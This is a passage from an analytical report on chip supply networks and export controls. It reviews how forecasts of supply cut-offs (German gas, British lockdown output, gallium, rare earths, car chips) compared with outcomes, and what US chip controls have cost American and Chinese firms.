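1. They searched ORBIS, a commercial database of companies, for descriptions that contained words such as "wafer" or "lithography". This gave 21,245 companies, of which 8,538 had their own websites.
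2. They collected 170 million of these companies' pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for the years 2015 to 2025.
3. They kept pages that linked to another chip company's website and contained a word such as "supply" or "partner". About 200,000 pages went on to the next step.
4. They used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to classify the relationship on each page as supply, partnership or ownership, and to work out its direction. The prompt told the model to report no relationship if the text was unclear.

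The last step cost only about $130. The resulting network contains over 1,300 companies, though no more than about 820 in any one year. TSMC, the chip industry's most important manufacturer, was missing from the web archive, so the researchers had to add its press releases and news pages separately.

To check the model, people read 100 of the pages. When the model identified a relationship, it was right 88% of the time, and it found 70% of the pages that contained one. That share fell to 65% when the type and direction also had to be right. With so small a sample, these rates could easily be off by several percentage points. They also measure only how well the model extracts relationships from a page, and most supply links never appear on a website.

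Comparing the website network with S&P Capital IQ gives some idea of how many links are missing. Among the 493 companies in both sources, the website network has 1,692 supply links and S&P has 3,031, but only 380 links appear in both. That is 2.3 times the overlap expected by chance, so both sources seem to contain real links. Köse and colleagues stress that 78% of the website links are new, meaning they are absent from S&P, but some of those must be mistakes.

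Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. The same method, applied to the overlap between the two sources, gives 3,031 × 1,692 / 380, or about 13,500 links among these companies, of which the sources together contain about 4,300. The estimate is crude. It is too high if many of the website links are wrong, and too low if both sources tend to include the same well-known relationships. Still, it suggests that a forecaster with access to both would miss most of the links even among the more visible chip companies.

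The website network reveals changes that slower sources might miss. Nvidia has become much more of an intermediary between other firms since 2022, and so has TSMC since 2020. Links between American and Chinese companies fell sharply in 2024 and 2025, which Köse and colleagues attribute to trade restrictions and export controls. But a company that fears new controls has a good reason to stop advertising its Chinese customers, so we can't tell from website data alone whether a link disappeared because the company lost a customer or because it deleted a web page.

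Even an accurate map of supply links would soon be out of date. Köse and colleagues cite research on tax records showing that around 55% of supply links change each year. Links between chipmakers and their main suppliers probably last longer than a typical firm's links with couriers and caterers, but there is no equivalent figure for chips alone.

### What remains unseen

Companies often don't know where their chips come from. In a survey of American companies about mature chips, published in December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security found that 44% could not tell whether their products contained chips made in Chinese foundries. Another 38% said some of their products did, and 17% said none did. Federal law required the companies to answer, so better cooperation would probably not have produced the missing information. The Bureau keeps individual answers confidential, so outside forecasters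 cannot use even the supply links that companies know about.

Supply-chain data also omit contract terms. A list may show that a memory maker supplies both a carmaker and a cloud company, but not which of them has a guaranteed quantity or a fixed price. These terms determine which customer runs short first, and that can greatly change the total loss, as in the earlier example of expensive and cheap cars. Tax records include the value of sales but not these terms.

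Inventories are also hard to observe. Company accounts give the total value of a firm's inventory, but not how many weeks' supply of a particular chip it holds. Inoue and Todo's figure of nine days came from fitting their simulation to the 2011 earthquake, and it would be a poor guess for a Chinese company that has spent a year preparing for a ban.

Renting compute leaves few traces in these sources. If a company in Shanghai rents accelerators in Malaysia, customs records show the chips as Malaysian imports. An input–output table combines the rent with payments for many other computer services. A supplier list may include the sale from Nvidia to the data centre's owner, but it is unlikely to include the tenant.

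None of the sources records how buyers use a chip after the sale, either. A cloud company can use the same accelerators to train a model one month and run a shopping website the next, without any new purchase or shipment. A forecaster may be able to estimate how many accelerators a control would keep out of a country, but would have to guess how many of them would have been used to train frontier models.

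## How forecasts fared when gas, minerals and car chips were cut off

Economists can test a forecast of a supply cut only if it was published beforehand and the cut then happened roughly as assumed. Two forecasts from network models nearly meet both conditions. One estimated what Germany would lose without Russian gas, and the other estimated how far British output would fall in the first pandemic lockdown. Most other published figures are stress scenarios, which estimate the damage from a cut of a chosen size without predicting that it will happen. China's actual cuts in mineral exports have been shorter or easier to evade than the cuts in these scenarios. The losses from cuts in the supply of cheap car chips are well documented, but the best-known forecasts came from industry consultants, not network models.

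### Germany without Russian gas

In early 2022, Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied gas. On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) forecast in *What if?* that German GDP would fall by 0.5% to 3% in the short run if Russian energy stopped arriving. A year and a half later, *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), co-written by two of the same group, gave the original range as 1% to 3%.

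The group wrote the paper in ten days and made its forecast with a version of Baqaee and Farhi's model that had 40 countries and 30 industries. The largest loss in its simulations was 2.3%. The group rounded this up to 3% because the model left out the further losses that occur when households pay more for energy and spend less on other things, and other people lose their jobs as a result.

Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. The head of one industry-funded institute warned of up to three million more unemployed. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on a television talk show that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that don't really work.

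Much of the disagreement was about how easily the economy could replace gas. Moll and colleagues illustrate this with a single production function for the whole country. If all other inputs stay fixed, it becomes

Y = [α g^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − α]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Y is output and g is the gas supply, both as fractions of their normal levels, α is the share of gas in spending, about 1%, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between gas and everything else. The table gives the percentage of output lost according to this formula.

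| Cut in gas supply | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 30 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Raising the elasticity from zero to 0.05 reduces the loss from a 20% cut in gas by a factor of more than seven. Gas is such a small part of costs that even a slight ability to replace it makes the loss much smaller. Engineers may be right that their furnace cannot run on anything else, but the country can still use less gas by importing glass.

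In the second row, where the elasticity is 0.05, increasing the cut from 20% to 30% raises the loss from 2.7% to 11.3%, which is close to the most pessimistic forecasts. A forecaster could therefore have predicted a disaster by assuming a somewhat larger shortage, without assuming that substitution was impossible.

Bachmann and colleagues also made a quick estimate with the second-order formula described earlier, using gas imports as a share of national spending in place of a Domar weight. They assumed that a 30% fall in gas imports would quadruple the share, from 1.2% to 4.8%, which gave a loss of about 1%. The share did roughly quadruple, from about 1% to 4%. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, economists could look up the later share only after the fact, so a good guess made in advance is evidence that the method can work.

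### What happened, and what it tests

Russia reduced the flow of gas through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. German GDP still grew by almost 2% in 2022, but it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Other suppliers, above all Norway, provided extra gas equal to 33% of usual consumption, and German users cut their consumption by 20%. Together these exceeded the loss, and the surplus went into storage. Industry used 26% less gas, but total industrial production barely fell. If every factory had needed a fixed amount of gas per unit of output, production would have fallen by about 26% too.

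Output in the most energy-intensive industries fell by almost 20%, but their customers mostly kept operating. The chemical company BASF, for example, sharply reduced ammonia production at its main German site and got ammonia from its plants abroad and from other producers instead. Moll and colleagues found no sign of the cascade that many people had feared, in which a shortage of glass would stop the production of bottles and then of medicines.

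However, a forecast of the loss from a cut-off compares GDP with what it would have been without the cut-off, which nobody can observe. In *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, Krebs (2023) used the forecasts that five German research institutes had agreed on before the crisis in its place. On this measure, Germany lost 4.3% of its output in the first year, more than in the pandemic year of 2020, and real wages were 3.4% lower than forecast.

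The 4.3% is above the top of Bachmann and colleagues' range, but as Krebs acknowledges, it includes all the effects of the war, such as greater uncertainty and the central bank's response, not just the loss of gas. It also includes any error in the institutes' forecasts of unusually strong growth. So it is better evidence that the war was expensive than that the gas forecast was too low.

Krebs also defends the pessimists, arguing that their worst case never happened. Simulations by the institutes and the German central bank had put the loss at 8% to more than 10% of quarterly GDP if gas ran short. Moll and colleagues reply that if the cut-off had reduced GDP by 12%, Germany would have to have been on course for growth of around 12%, which is absurd. This is a good argument against a 12% loss from the shortage that occurred, but it does not rule out such a loss from a larger shortage.

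The cut-off also came later than the forecast assumed, which left five months to fill the gas stores. Moll and colleagues calculate that if the gas had stopped at the end of March, the stores would still have been about 25% full at the end of the following winter, instead of 65%. They assume that consumption and other imports would have been the same, which seems reasonable but is hard to check. Two of the three economists were judging their own forecast, and Krebs had written one of the pessimistic studies.

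The forecasts were less accurate about who would save gas. In August 2022, just before gas deliveries stopped completely, Bachmann's group described how users might cut consumption.

| Users | Predicted cut | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 26% | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 16% | 17% |
| Power stations | 45% | 2% |
| Total | 25% | 20% |

Power stations burned almost as much gas as usual because many French nuclear reactors were out of service and a drought had reduced hydropower. A model of the German gas market could hardly have predicted either. Germany still coped because extra imports from other countries, bought at very high prices, replaced most of the missing gas, and industry and households made up the rest by using less.

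Government policy helped too. Germany gave each household a payment based on its past gas consumption instead of capping the price, so households still saved the full market price of each unit of gas they didn't use. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Tarek Hassan points out that forecasts of this kind depend on such price signals. The same shortage could do more damage if a government rationed the scarce input or capped its price.

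Hassan also compared what companies told the public with what they told investors. In March 2022 the head of BASF warned that losing Russian gas could destroy German prosperity, but a month later he told investors how the company would adapt. Even in the third quarter of 2022, gas supply accounted for only about 2% of the mentions of risk in German companies' calls with investors. Forecasters who rely on industry estimates of the damage from chip controls should probably compare those estimates with what the companies tell investors.

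### British output in the first lockdown

A very different network model did well in 2020. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) simulated the British economy as the government closed and gradually reopened it. Firms in the model use up stocks of inputs, and prices do not rise to balance supply and demand. A missing input stops production only if industry analysts had rated it essential to that industry, as iron ore is to steelmaking. A restaurant that runs short of consultants stays open.

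*In and out of lockdown* reports a forecast, released on 21 May 2020, that UK GDP would be 21.5% lower in the second quarter of that year than in the last quarter of 2019. The Office for National Statistics later estimated the fall at 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions was 16.6%, and the Bank of England expected 30%.

This is one of the best results for any network model, but half the quarter had already passed when the forecast appeared. The forecast also relied on earlier estimates of the lockdown's direct effects, based on which jobs people could do at home and which goods they would stop buying. Closed shops and restaurants presumably accounted for much of the fall, so any model with an accurate list of closures might have come fairly close. However, Pichler says in the Complexity Science Hub's *Predicting the economic downturn during the pandemic* that supply disruptions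 hit several industries and that including them was key to making good forecasts.

The model in *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2022) predicted total output better than the output of single industries. Its results depended heavily on the production recipes and on how much inventory firms held. The usual shortcut of ranking industries by their output multipliers, which come from the Leontief inverse, was only mildly useful. For chips, this suggests that a forecaster would gain more from asking engineers which parts a factory cannot do without than from refining the table of payments between industries.

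The British model had rigid production recipes and the German one had flexible prices, yet both gave good forecasts. This is probably because the British model covered a few weeks of closures, while the German one covered a full year in which firms could look for alternatives. We therefore can't tell from these two cases which kind of model to use for a chip control that begins suddenly and lasts for years.

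### Gallium and germanium

Gallium and germanium go into infrared lenses and fibre-optic cables as well as chips. China produces more than 90% of the world's primary gallium and more germanium than any other country. In July 2023, it announced that exporters would need licences for both.

The US Geological Survey then modeled a complete stop in China's net exports of gallium and germanium. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimates that US GDP would fall by $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. Gallium alone would account for $3.1 billion, and more than 40% of the total loss would be in semiconductor manufacturing. The loss is about 0.01% of US GDP, but it is large compared with the small markets for the two metals.

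The model assumes that after a disruption, businesses and consumers try to keep trading as they did before. It searches a table of 405 American industries for the pattern of sales closest to the old one but needing no more gallium and germanium than is still available. It also allows for stocks, higher prices and spare capacity outside China.

Earlier models of this type treated all of an industry's output as dependent on the scarce metal. The Survey's model adds a figure for each industry, the share of output that uses the metal. If 10% of an industry's output contains gallium, the shortage can directly stop only that 10%, and any further fall must come from the industry's trade with others. This partly avoids the errors from merging different chips in one row of a table. The Survey acknowledges that this method works badly if the products that contain gallium have very different customers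 from the industry's other products. An industry that makes both power chips for electric cars and ordinary memory chips would be one such case.

The actual restrictions did not cause a loss visible in national figures. *Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, a European Central Bank paper by Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, reports that American consumption of the two metals did not change materially in 2023 and 2024. When China banned sales to the United States outright, traders rerouted the metals through third countries.

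The Survey's model simulated a different scenario from the ban, so this is not a failure of the model. It removes all of China's net exports, whereas the ban stopped exports to only one country and left Chinese companies free to sell to others that could resell the metals. Anyone who had used the $3.4 billion figure to forecast the ban's effects would have been wrong mainly about enforcement. The metals are also easy to divert because gallium looks the same whichever country it comes from.

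### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. They are used mainly in powerful permanent magnets for electric motors, missiles and disk drives. The world market for rare earth oxides is worth only about $6 billion a year. China refines around 90% of the most important rare earths and makes a similar share of the magnets.

In the International Monetary Fund paper *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026) modelled an 80% cut in rare earth supply for six countries. They added rare earths and magnets to a table of American industries and traced the shortage through each country's production network. They describe the result as a stress scenario, not a forecast.

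If firms can hardly replace the missing inputs, GDP falls by 1.8% in Japan, 1.5% in the United States and 1.2% in Germany, and American car production falls by 9%. Bogmans and colleagues consider this case relevant for the first year. If firms can easily replace the inputs, as they might after five years or more, the average loss is 0.006%.

The elasticity of substitution is 0.015 in the first version and 0.8 in the second. To find out why the results differ, Bogmans and colleagues lowered only the elasticity between rare earths and other material inputs, keeping the rest at 0.8. This change accounted for about 97% of the gap. It hardly mattered whether carmakers' customers, or the suppliers of steel and glass, could adapt.

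Almost all of the forecast therefore depends on one number, and Bogmans and colleagues concede that there is little evidence for its short-run value. Most of the elasticities that Boehm and colleagues measured after the Tōhoku earthquake were above 0.015, but they covered broad groups of materials, which should be easier to replace than a specialised magnet.

The losses are also larger because the model assumes that rare earths are already so scarce at the start that firms effectively pay three and a half times the market price. Bogmans and colleagues call this conservative because some prices rose much more in 2025, when yttrium became up to 4,400% more expensive in Europe. But yttrium isn't typical of the group, since four other metals, all used in magnets, make up 96% of the market's value.

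The ranking of countries is less certain than it appears from the headline figures, which measure GDP relative to the price of imported goods. In real GDP terms, Germany loses 2.1% and the United States 1.5%, which reverses their order. The model also assumes that rare earths make up the same share of purchased inputs for German and American carmakers. It can therefore show how differences in the car industry's size and connections affect the loss, but not how differences in design do.

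A simpler method would have given another ranking. It adds up the value that industries create in products containing any rare earths, so a $100,000 truck counts in full even if only its catalyst contains them. By this measure, 2.5% of German GDP and 0.8% of American GDP are at risk. The network model's estimated loss is about half as large for Germany and almost twice as large for the United States.

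Aguilar and colleagues chose a milder scenario, in which China restricts exports severely but not completely for 18 months. They ran it through three models and found that US output would fall by 0.3% to 0.6%.

| | Bogmans and colleagues | Aguilar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cut | 80% | Partial, about 50% for the US in one model |
| Duration | Persistent | 18 months |
| Short-run elasticity | 0.015 | Around 0.10 in two of the models |
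| Loss of US output | 1.5% | 0.3% to 0.6% |

The two papers disagree less than their main results suggest, because those results depend more on the choice of scenario than on the choice of model. When Aguilar and colleagues assume a nearly total ban and almost no substitution, the loss in their network model rises to about 1.7%, close to the IMF figure.

The model also predicts that China would gain at first, because its own manufacturers would keep their supply while foreign rivals went short. The gain would fade as customers abroad became poorer and bought fewer Chinese goods. Export controls on finished AI accelerators differ because the exporter gives up sales of its most valuable product.

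### The rare earth disruptions so far

On 4 April 2025, shortly after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and some magnets. In May, its exports of permanent magnets were about 70% lower than a year earlier. Even magnets that the rules did not cover became hard to get. Ford shut a factory, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model. Exports then recovered, and global supply-chain pressures stayed low, even in the industries most exposed to rare earths.

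Aguilar and colleagues based the size of their shock on this episode, but the real restrictions lasted about two months rather than the 18 they modeled. Western companies probably had enough stock for two to six months. The episode therefore ended around when the models predict serious damage would begin, so the lack of a recession is weak evidence about whether they are right. The factory stoppages confirm that some firms could not replace a very cheap input at short notice.

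Even the size of the cut is uncertain. For the main restricted products, Chinese customs data show a 69% fall in exports to the United States, while American data show a 37% fall in imports. Goods in transit and shipments through other countries might explain part of the gap. In a model where losses grow faster than the shortage, the difference between 37% and 69% makes the damage hard to predict.

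In an earlier and longer dispute, China reportedly halted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, when Japan relied on China for 80% to 90% of its supply. World prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their previous level and stayed high for about five years, but the effect on the Japanese economy as a whole was negligible. Some supply continued through smuggling. Japanese firms recycled old products, stopped using rare earths where they added little value, and adopted designs they had already developed. By 2012, Hitachi had shown a motor without rare earths, and Aichi had a magnet that did not need dysprosium, one of the scarcest rare earths.

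Aguilar and colleagues think China deliberately avoids complete bans because a complete ban would push customers to find permanent replacements and destroy its influence. If so, the mild outcomes partly reflect China's restraint and are weaker evidence about the effects of a control intended to be permanent.

### Cheap chips and stopped assembly lines

The clearest evidence that a cheap part can stop production of an expensive product comes from the shortage of mature chips, the kind made with older processes for cars and appliances. When car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, carmakers cancelled their chip orders, and chipmakers gave the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. Car sales recovered sooner than expected, and carmakers had to wait behind those customers for chips. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese chip plant made the shortage worse in early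 2021.

Forecasters repeatedly underestimated the car chip shortage. In January 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners expected it to cost carmakers $61 billion in revenue that year. AlixPartners raised the figure to $110 billion in May and $210 billion in September, when it expected carmakers to build 7.7 million fewer vehicles. S&P Global Mobility, which tracks car production, later put the loss for 2021 at more than 9.5 million vehicles, roughly a tenth of a normal year's output.

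The September forecast amounts to about $27,000 in lost revenue per vehicle. Even if each missing vehicle had lacked $500 worth of chips, those chips would have been worth less than $4 billion in total. The long-run rule, which counts only the value of the missing input, would have underestimated the loss by a factor of more than 50. Elliott and Jackson's short-run rule, which counts the value of the finished goods, would have been much closer.

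But the shortage lasted far longer than the few months in which that rule should hold. Carmakers adapted by saving scarce chips for their most profitable models, and some sold cars without features such as heated seats. Car prices rose, so buyers bore part of the cost. Lost production is therefore a good measure of how badly the factories were disrupted, but a poor measure of what the shortage cost the carmakers.

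The Nexperia dispute of 2025 is closer to an export control. Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple chips, many of which cost only a few cents. In September the Dutch government intervened in the company, and China responded by restricting exports of the chips Nexperia made in China. Aguilar and colleagues report that this disrupted supplies to European carmakers, and that the two sides paused their measures in November amid fears of production shutdowns. The disruption also led Honda to stop production at a plant in Mexico.

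Nexperia had no monopoly on any advanced technology, and other companies make similar parts, but a carmaker has to test and approve a new part before using it, which can take months. The locations of company headquarters also didn't show where supply could be cut off. Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe but sent them to China for packaging, so an order from the Chinese government could stop a German assembly line from receiving chips whose wafers were made in Germany.

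The dispute was too short to show how much a longer one would have reduced output. Neither case tests a published network forecast, but both contradict any model that uses a chip's price to measure its importance in the first months of a cutoff.

Gas was also a small part of Germany's costs, but losing Russian gas caused much less disruption than the car chip shortage. Norwegian gas works in the same boilers, and buyers can attract shipments headed elsewhere by paying enough. Carmakers can use only the chips they have approved for a car's electronics, and paying more does not speed up approval by much. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is similarly hard to replace, because accelerator makers have to design and test each product around particular memory stacks. The car chip shortage is therefore probably a better guide to the first year without HBM than the German gas forecast, even though the gas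 forecast has the better record.

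## Who has paid for the US chip controls: forecasts and measured costs

American chip controls have been in force long enough to compare economists' forecasts with customs records, share prices and company accounts. There are two published forecasts of who would gain and lose. One comes from a trade model with five industries, and the other from something closer to a spreadsheet. Neither uses a production network model like those economists tested on the Tōhoku earthquake, but their errors still show which features of the chip industry a forecast has to include.

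### A trade model with two grades of chip

*Modeling Semiconductor Export Restrictions and the US-China Trade Conflict* (Funke and Wende, 2023) divides the world into the United States, China and everyone else. Its model has five industries: cutting-edge chips, lower-grade chips, other industrial inputs, low-tech final goods and high-tech final goods. Buyers can easily swap one lower-grade chip for another, but cutting-edge chips are hard to replace. An export control bans the sale of some percentage of chip varieties to China, and the model traces the effects quarter by quarter.

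| Chips that China can no longer buy | Fall in Chinese GDP |
|---|---|
| 50% of American varieties | 0.3% |
| 80% of American varieties | Just over 0.6% |
| 80% of cutting-edge varieties from all other countries | Almost 1.1% |

The United States also loses in the model, but less than China. American chipmakers sell less, while American makers of high-tech goods gain because chips that cannot go to China become cheaper at home. Chinese makers of high-tech goods lose inputs, and Chinese makers of lower-grade chips win some of the customers who can no longer buy better ones. Chipmakers in other countries gain if the United States acts alone and lose if their own governments adopt the controls too.

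The banned percentages are guesses about how strictly officials would enforce the rules, which was hard to predict. According to Funke and Wende, BIS denied 0.5% of the applications it reviewed for technology exports to China in 2020 and 53.4% in 2021.

Funke and Wende also compared a ban with an export tax. A 400% tax multiplies the price by five, so a buyer with a fixed budget can afford a fifth as many chips, the same 80% cut. Chinese buyers lose some chips altogether under a ban, whereas under a tax they can still buy any chip but must pay the tax to the government that collects it. The two harms are about equal in the model, so China's GDP falls by about the same amount either way, but only the tax raises revenue. The US Constitution forbids export taxes, so the model applies the tax only to chips from other countries.

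### ITIF's estimate of a complete break with China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a much simpler forecast in November 2025. *Decoupling Risks* estimates what American chipmakers would lose if they could sell nothing to China. Chinese buyers spent about $151 billion on chips in 2024, and American firms supplied 50.7% of them, so the first-year loss would be $77 billion.

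ITIF then divides these sales among other countries in proportion to their existing shares of the world market for each type of chip. South Korean firms gain $20.6 billion, EU firms $15.3 billion, Taiwanese firms $14.1 billion, Japanese firms $12.3 billion and Chinese firms $9.1 billion, and firms elsewhere gain the rest. The gains add up to exactly the American loss, so Chinese buyers in the model get all the chips they want from other suppliers, and the model cannot show any harm to them.

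ITIF also assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule. With the rule in force, TSMC could not simply take over Nvidia's Chinese sales. ITIF further assumes that American firms have the same share of the Chinese market for every type of chip, although it concedes that the share varies.

The $77 billion figure is for a scenario more severe than the current controls, which ITIF describes as limited. ITIF also calculates milder scenarios in which American firms lose 50%, 25% or 10% of their Chinese sales. The 10% case, meant to represent the Entity List, costs them $7.7 billion. ITIF assumes these percentages, so its model doesn't estimate how much trade a given rule would stop, which is the hardest part of the forecast.

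The job figures are usually the best-known part of such forecasts. ITIF divides the American chip industry's $318 billion in revenue by its 345,000 employees to get about $920,000 per job. At that rate, losing $77 billion in revenue would eliminate more than 80,000 jobs. ITIF then multiplies that number by 5.7 to estimate almost 500,000 further job losses in the rest of the economy, including at restaurants where chip engineers eat.

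The multiplier of 5.7, the number of other jobs each chip job supports, comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the chipmakers. If the industry shrank, many of the people who lost their jobs would find others, and the long-run models described earlier assume that all of them would. The 500,000 is therefore better read as the number of people who might have to change jobs than as a lasting fall in employment.

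The link between revenue and chip jobs is also doubtful. Nvidia had $58.8 billion more revenue in the quarter to October 2026 than in the same quarter a year earlier. If that increase lasted a year, ITIF's ratio would imply about 255,000 more jobs, equal to three-quarters of the American chip industry's workforce in 2024. But Nvidia's operating expenses rose by only $3.4 billion, which would be about $13,000 for each of those jobs even if the whole increase had gone to them.

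ITIF concludes that policymakers should keep chip controls "to a minimum". It had argued much the same in *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023), before it built the model. The argument is reasonable, because designing a chip costs a great deal before the first sale, and a company with fewer customers has to spread that cost over fewer chips. If American firms kept spending 17.7% of their revenue on research, losing $77 billion in revenue would cut that spending by about $14 billion a year. However, the model includes no benefits from controls, so its results could only support having fewer of them.

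### What American suppliers lost

In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024, revised February 2025), Crosignani, Han and colleagues measured American companies' losses directly. They used the dates when BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two related lists, and a commercial database of supply links to find these organisations' American suppliers. They then compared each supplier with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customers on the lists.

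Within 20 days of a listing being announced, the affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% more than market movements would explain. The 156 suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Their share prices showed no clear fall in the ten days before the announcement, which suggests that the listings surprised investors.

The $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects investors' expectations of profits in all future years. It is not comparable to ITIF's $77 billion, which is one year's sales. The total also depends heavily on the largest companies, because a 2.5% fall in the value of one very large company is a bigger dollar loss than the same percentage fall at dozens of small ones.

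Investors were right to worry. Company accounts show that the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, compared with similar firms, over the three years after a listing. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Investment in buildings and equipment did not change significantly. Banks reduced their term loans to these suppliers and charged them higher interest rates.

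These results give some support to ITIF's method for direct jobs, since employment fell by about three-quarters as much as revenue. The same ratio would give about 64,000 lost chip jobs in ITIF's scenario of a complete break with China, instead of more than 80,000. The results provide no support for the multiplier, because Crosignani and colleagues did not follow jobs outside the affected firms.

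The suppliers also gave up more trade than the law required. They became 50% to 75% more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and they formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared BIS would list more firms or that unlisted customers would resell to listed ones. A forecaster who counted only sales to listed firms would miss this part of the loss.

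Three years later, the suppliers had no more customers in the United States or in allied countries than before. The database counts customers, not the value of their orders, so existing customers could have bought more. But the suppliers' revenue fell, so any extra orders did not make up for the lost ones. Veetil's model of sanctions, in which exporters sell all their forbidden goods elsewhere, would have been too optimistic for these firms.

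*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 paper from the US Census Bureau, reports a similar spread of losses after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American firms sold less of the targeted goods to Russia, but they also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The losses spread even though Russia was a much smaller market than China for most American exporters.

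Neither study isolates the cost of the chip controls. Crosignani and colleagues included every listed Chinese customer, regardless of what it bought, though most of the affected suppliers make electronics or industrial machinery. Listing a company also differs from the October 2022 rule, which restricted sales of certain chips to all of China. Crosignani and colleagues' share price and accounting data end in 2022, just before demand for accelerators rose sharply.

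### How the trade in chips and equipment changed

Bonnet and colleagues examined the rules that apply to all Chinese buyers. They used monthly customs data on 32 product types from January 2017 to August 2024, covering exports from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies. Four sets of American rules took effect during that period, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023.

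To separate the effect of the controls from everything else that changed in those years, Bonnet and colleagues compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled chip products to China. If sales of all chip products to China had slumped together, for example, the slump would not count as an effect of the controls.

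| Exporter | Change in chip exports to China | Change in equipment exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −22% | Not significant |
| European Union | Not significant | +139% |
| Japan | −16% | +65% |
| Singapore | +37% | +94% |
| South Korea | Not significant | Not significant |
| Malaysia | Not significant | Not significant |
| Taiwan | −26% | −38% |

The fall in American chip exports, which Bonnet and colleagues round down to 21%, is uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the data are compatible with anything from no fall to one of almost 40%. The method may also exaggerate the fall. If an American company sends a chip to Mexico because it cannot send it to China, exports to China fall and exports to other countries rise, so the same chip adds twice to the gap between them.

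Bonnet and colleagues also converted the fall into the export tax that would have had the same effect:

equivalent tax = percentage fall in exports / trade elasticity

The trade elasticity is the percentage by which exports fall when their price rises by 1%. If it is 5, a typical value, the American controls reduced chip exports by as much as a 4.3% tax would have. This figure is low for a near ban, probably because customs codes don't separate accelerators from ordinary processors, so it averages a severe restriction on a few chips with no restriction on most of the others.

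American exports are also a poor measure of what American chip designers lost. An Nvidia accelerator shipped directly from TSMC to Shanghai counts as a Taiwanese export, so some of the 26% fall in Taiwan's chip exports must be lost sales for American companies. A table of costs by country would assign the chip's whole value to Taiwan, although Nvidia would have kept most of the profit.

Equipment exports from the other six economies, by contrast, rose by 66% on average, or about $11.5 billion a year. A stricter test, which allows for changes in Chinese demand for broad groups of products, reduces the estimated rise to 37%, but it remains clear. The increase was small at first and grew after about eight months. It was larger after the November 2023 rule (74%) than after the October 2022 rule (28%).

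American toolmakers lost some of their share of a growing Chinese market, but their equipment exports to China did not fall significantly. Most of the extra $11.5 billion therefore cannot be trade diverted from them to European and Japanese toolmakers. Chinese companies were buying more machines from almost everyone, and their total equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier.

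Stockpiling explains much of the growth. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own equipment controls in 2023 after American pressure, and Chinese companies had a strong reason to order machines before those controls took effect. Buyers who could not get ASML's most advanced machines reportedly bought more of the older models that it could still sell. The European and Japanese gains may therefore shrink once the new fabs have their machines, but the data end in August 2024, which is too early to show whether they will.

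Customs records also list where a machine was shipped from, not who owns the factory, so some of Singapore's gain may belong to American companies with plants there. Equipment exports from the six economies to South-East Asia also rose by at least 21%, which could mean that some machines went on to China or that chipmakers were building more plants outside China. Bonnet and colleagues found no similar rise in American exports to the region.

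### Chinese companies shrank but kept buying and inventing

Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies that BIS put on its lists lost American suppliers but quickly found new Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. The companies' existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied public and private Chinese firms between 2012 and 2024. They estimate that being added to the Entity List left a firm's revenue 58% lower, its total assets 36% lower and its workforce 33% smaller than they would otherwise have been. Measures of firms' ability to pay their debts did not change significantly, so most listed firms survived.

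These findings are consistent with each other if the new suppliers were worse than the old ones. A phone maker that replaces an American processor with a slower Chinese one has the same number of suppliers, but fewer people will buy its phones. Some of the fall may also come from listed firms moving business to new companies under other names, which would make the listed firms look smaller without any loss to their owners. Albertson and colleagues could not see whether this happened. BIS may also choose to list firms whose prospects differ from those of the comparison group.

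Many studies have found that Chinese firms respond to export controls by doing more research. Albertson and colleagues cite one that found exposed firms raised their research spending by roughly 50% and filed more patents after a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses. They also cite four recent papers that link the Entity List to better innovation performance, more patents or higher research spending as a share of revenue.

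Research intensity is misleading here because it can rise just because revenue falls. If a firm keeps spending 10 on research while its revenue falls from 100 to 42, its research intensity rises from 10% to 24%. The increases in research spending and patents are more convincing, but they do not show that the research succeeded, and a firm that spends years reinventing an American part has less money for anything new. The research costs the firm money now and could make the controls less effective later.

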